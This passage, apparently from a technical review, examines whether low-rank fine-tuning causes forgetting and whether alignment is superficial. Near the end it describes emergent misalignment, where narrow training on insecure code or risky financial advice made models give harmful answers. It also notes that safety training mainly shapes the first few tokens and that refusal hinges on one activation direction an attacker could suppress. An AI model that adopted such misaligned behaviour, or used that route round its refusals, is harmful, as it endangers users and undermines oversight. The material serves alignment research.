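The formula also helps explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. A rank-1 adapter puts all its energy into one direction, whereas the strongest direction of Altaf's supervised Qwen delta held only 4.2% of the energy on average. A rank-1 change of the same total size would be about five times as strong in its top direction, and therefore much more likely to cross the threshold. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update so widely that the update stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

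### Whether the intruders cause the forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested causation by shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. Both columns of the table show relative changes for the Llama-2-7B models when they halved that intruder.

| Training data and adapter rank | Test accuracy (%) | Forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −6.6 | −40.4 |
| Mathematics, rank 64 | −4.4 | −22.3 |
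| Mathematics, rank 256 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.6 | −24.4 |
| Code, rank 64 | −3.3 | −8.3 |
| Code, rank 256 | −1.3 | −10.2 |

Forgetting fell every time, usually with a small loss of accuracy. When the team instead shrank a neighbouring singular vector from pretraining in the RoBERTa models, forgetting increased. The comparison is unfair because shrinking a pretrained direction damages the original model, while shrinking almost any part of an adapter's change moves the weights back towards it. A fairer control would shrink the whole adapter by the same amount, but the team did not run one.

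Xie and Alanwar compared interventions of equal size and report that layers past the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. They also scaled up 16 adapters and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the median threshold and the strength at which the loss on Wikipedia text clearly worsened. They then used the thresholds to limit each layer's strongest directions, which reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting its task performance. These results are good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting.

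The number of intruders is still a crude measure of the damage. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes a rival to LoRA, found that a layer with a moderate number of intruders could have a large share of its update in new directions, and vice versa.

Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of lost ability in a chat model. Altaf found that a random weight change that destroyed Qwen3-0.6B's mathematics ability raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 18.1 to 33.1. The real post-training change raised perplexity more, to 50.1, but improved the mathematics score. An assistant learns to write differently from Wikipedia, so some of the increase in perplexity is an intended result of training rather than forgetting.

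Intruders may matter more when training has several stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruders. The adapters matched full fine-tuning on the first task but lost earlier abilities faster as training continued, especially at low ranks. A developer who merges separate adapters for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning might see the same faster loss of earlier abilities.

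### A rank-1 adapter and the top direction of a full delta

A rank-1 adapter could score as well as full fine-tuning either by learning the strongest direction of the full weight change or by finding a different solution. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* compared a rank-1 adapter with full fine-tuning after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. It reports near-zero overall similarity, but this result is uninformative because the printed formula has a flaw.

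For two rank-1 matrices, the correct cosine is simple. Let $a$ and $b$ be the adapter's output and input directions, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ those of the full delta's strongest component, all with length 1. Then

$$\cos(\Delta W_{\mathrm{LoRA}}, \Delta W_1) = (a^{\top}u_1)(b^{\top}v_1)$$

If the output directions are 60 degrees apart and the input directions 89 degrees apart, the overall cosine is 0.5 × 0.017, or about 0.009, so the overall similarity can be tiny even when the outputs agree substantially. The study did find consistently smaller angles on the output side, but it gives no chance baseline. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. This model's key and value matrices have 512 outputs and 3,584 inputs, which gives 0.044 for outputs and 0.017 for inputs. Chance alone would therefore produce smaller angles on the output side in those matrices,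 and on the input side in matrices with more outputs than inputs.

Qi and colleagues compared the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning with those from the reinforcement learning stage that followed. The cosines were all small, but nine of 12 differed significantly from chance, based on a comparison with random matrices of the same shapes. Six of these were negative, which suggests that reinforcement learning partly reversed the earlier change, and three were positive.

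The study of the rank-1 adapter explains the asymmetry between $a$ and $b$ from one token's gradient. The update to $a$ points along the error signal at the layer's output, and the update to $b$ points along the layer's input. According to the study, inputs vary more with context than error signals do, which makes $b$ harder to align. This is plausible, but the two gradient formulas are symmetric, so the asymmetry has to come from the data. Measuring how much the inputs and error signals vary would test the explanation.

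Even a reliable difference in direction would not imply different behaviour. Altaf's two full DPO runs, which used different seeds and data samples, overlapped by only 0.28 in their strongest output directions. An adapter may therefore differ from one full fine-tuning run no more than a second full run would.

### What has been tested after preference tuning

The evidence on intruders comes mainly from training other than preference tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied models tuned on classification, code, mathematics and instructions, and Xie and Alanwar trained their adapters on mathematics and instructions. These studies don't establish how often intruders appear after RLHF or DPO.

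A rough calculation suggests they could be rare when the weight change is small. OLMo 2's DPO stage changed the weights by 0.4% of their size. A pretrained matrix with a stable rank of 300 has a largest singular value of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 5.8%, of its size. Even if all the DPO change went into one direction, it would be about 7% as strong as the matrix's strongest direction. Xie and Alanwar found that the threshold was within a factor of two of the largest singular value in 71% of cases, so 7% is probably far too weak. But an adapter trained at ten times the learning rate might move the weights much further than full DPO did.

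Sun and colleagues found a gap in factual accuracy between an RLHF adapter and a fully fine-tuned model. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model behave differently, although the two they compared had trained for different numbers of steps. Altaf compared the directions of DPO weight changes, but all of them came from full fine-tuning. No study seems to have run a more complete test, which would train an adapter and a full model to the same held-out preference accuracy, then compare their general knowledge, refusals and resistance to later training.

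### From few directions to superficial alignment

The argument from low rank to shallow alignment has two premises:

1. Alignment changes a model's weights in only a few directions.
2. A change in only a few directions is superficial.

The argument that alignment is superficial assumes that preference tuning makes low-rank weight changes and that low-rank changes are shallow. The first premise is doubtful for full fine-tuning, because the weight changes from DPO have a few strong directions but most of their energy is spread across a long tail of weaker ones. The success of small adapters shows only that a few directions can be enough for preference tuning.

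The conclusion resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which style or format to answer in. Altaf cites evidence on both sides. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that base and aligned models differ mainly in which stylistic tokens they choose, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that post-training keeps improving reasoning as the data grows. Neither finding depends on the rank of the weight change.

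According to Altaf, *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that the effective rank of each full weight matrix stayed at about 85% of the maximum. The paper took this stability as a sign that post-training is superficial. This differs from the argument that tuning changes the weights in only a few directions, since a delta of any rank can leave the effective rank of $W$ almost unchanged.

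### What an unchanged effective rank shows

Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, post-training changed the effective rank of $W$ by only 0.06%. But in the smaller model, the random change that ruined its ability to do mathematics also left the effective rank almost unchanged.

In a second, more telling version of the test, Altaf gave the random change the same singular values as the real post-training delta and randomised only its directions. The two changes therefore had the same rank by every measure, yet GSM8K accuracy still fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. Singular values alone can't distinguish a helpful change from a ruinous one, so they can hardly distinguish a deep change from a shallow one.

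The effective rank of the weights also changes very little during pretraining. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pretrained matrices average 84.6% of the maximum effective rank, compared with 92.8% for random matrices of the same shapes. Pretraining starts from random weights and produces all of the base model's abilities, yet it appears to have lowered effective rank by less than a tenth. A tiny change after post-training is therefore unsurprising.

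A defender of the *Timber* argument could reply that random changes are irrelevant because developers only release models that work. Across seven pairs of models, random changes moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones did. Post-training may therefore preserve something about the original structure. Qi and colleagues also concluded this from their finding that post-training mostly reconnects existing directions.

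As a control for their removal test, Qi and colleagues also removed a random part of the change with the same energy as the diagonal part. In one series of models, removing the diagonal part lowered mathematics scores by 4.3 points, while removing the random part lowered them by 15.2. In the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing the diagonal part lowered scores more. Even if post-training usually reuses existing directions, it could greatly alter a model's behaviour by changing which inputs lead to which outputs. Altaf claims only that effective rank cannot show whether post-training is deep.

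### Broad effects from a rank-1 adapter

The second premise depends on what "superficial" means. A change might be superficial because it affects only style, because it fails in unfamiliar situations, or because later training easily undoes it. Rank guarantees none of these. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output by

$$\Delta y = \alpha\, b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

where $a$ is now the input direction and $b$ the output direction. Every input $x$ moves the output along the same line, but by a different amount, and the later layers can turn that movement into very different responses.

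Emergent misalignment is a real example. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice and sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A language model scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply after training, so a rank-1 change can evidently affect behavior well beyond its training topic.

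The team saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. The training was also supervised, so the result does not show what a rank-1 adapter learns from preference pairs. Still, this one case refutes the general claim that a change in few directions must have narrow effects.

The evidence is less clear on whether the change was superficial in the sense of being easy to undo. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The difference in length had made the model look both easy to realign and resistant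 to further misalignment.

The same study also casts doubt on using the adapter's weights to track behaviour. The adapter's direction changed abruptly around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed in those too.

### What would be evidence of depth

Testing behaviour in situations the training data did not cover would give better evidence. If a preference learned from short English chats persists in other languages, long conversations and tasks with tools, it is deep in one important sense, whatever the rank of the weight change. Some evidence of this kind suggests that alignment is shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, which helps explain why a model may continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Comparing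 how often an adapter and a fully fine-tuned model with equal refusal rates continue such answers would show whether limiting the rank makes the problem worse.

Another useful test is whether a learned preference survives later training. Rao and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who argue that aligned models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. To test whether low-rank changes are more fragile, researchers could take two models that have learned the same preference equally well, train both on the same new data and measure how much of the preference remains. The new data would need controls for length and format. Testing several learning rates would also help, since one model might appear more durable only because it learns the new data more slowly.

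Causal tests on activations, the signals that pass between a model's layers, can show how a preference works. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another while both process the same prompt, then check whether the second model's behaviour changes. Altaf cites a study by Chaudhury (2025) that used this method to trace the effect of preference tuning to a few middle layers. Being confined to a few layers does not make the effect superficial. A stronger test is whether the same patch transfers the preference on many unfamiliar prompts.

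Breadth and robustness need separate tests, as refusals show. Rao and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusals. One direction can thus control a general behaviour, but an attacker who can edit the activations may be able to disable that behaviour by suppressing that direction alone.
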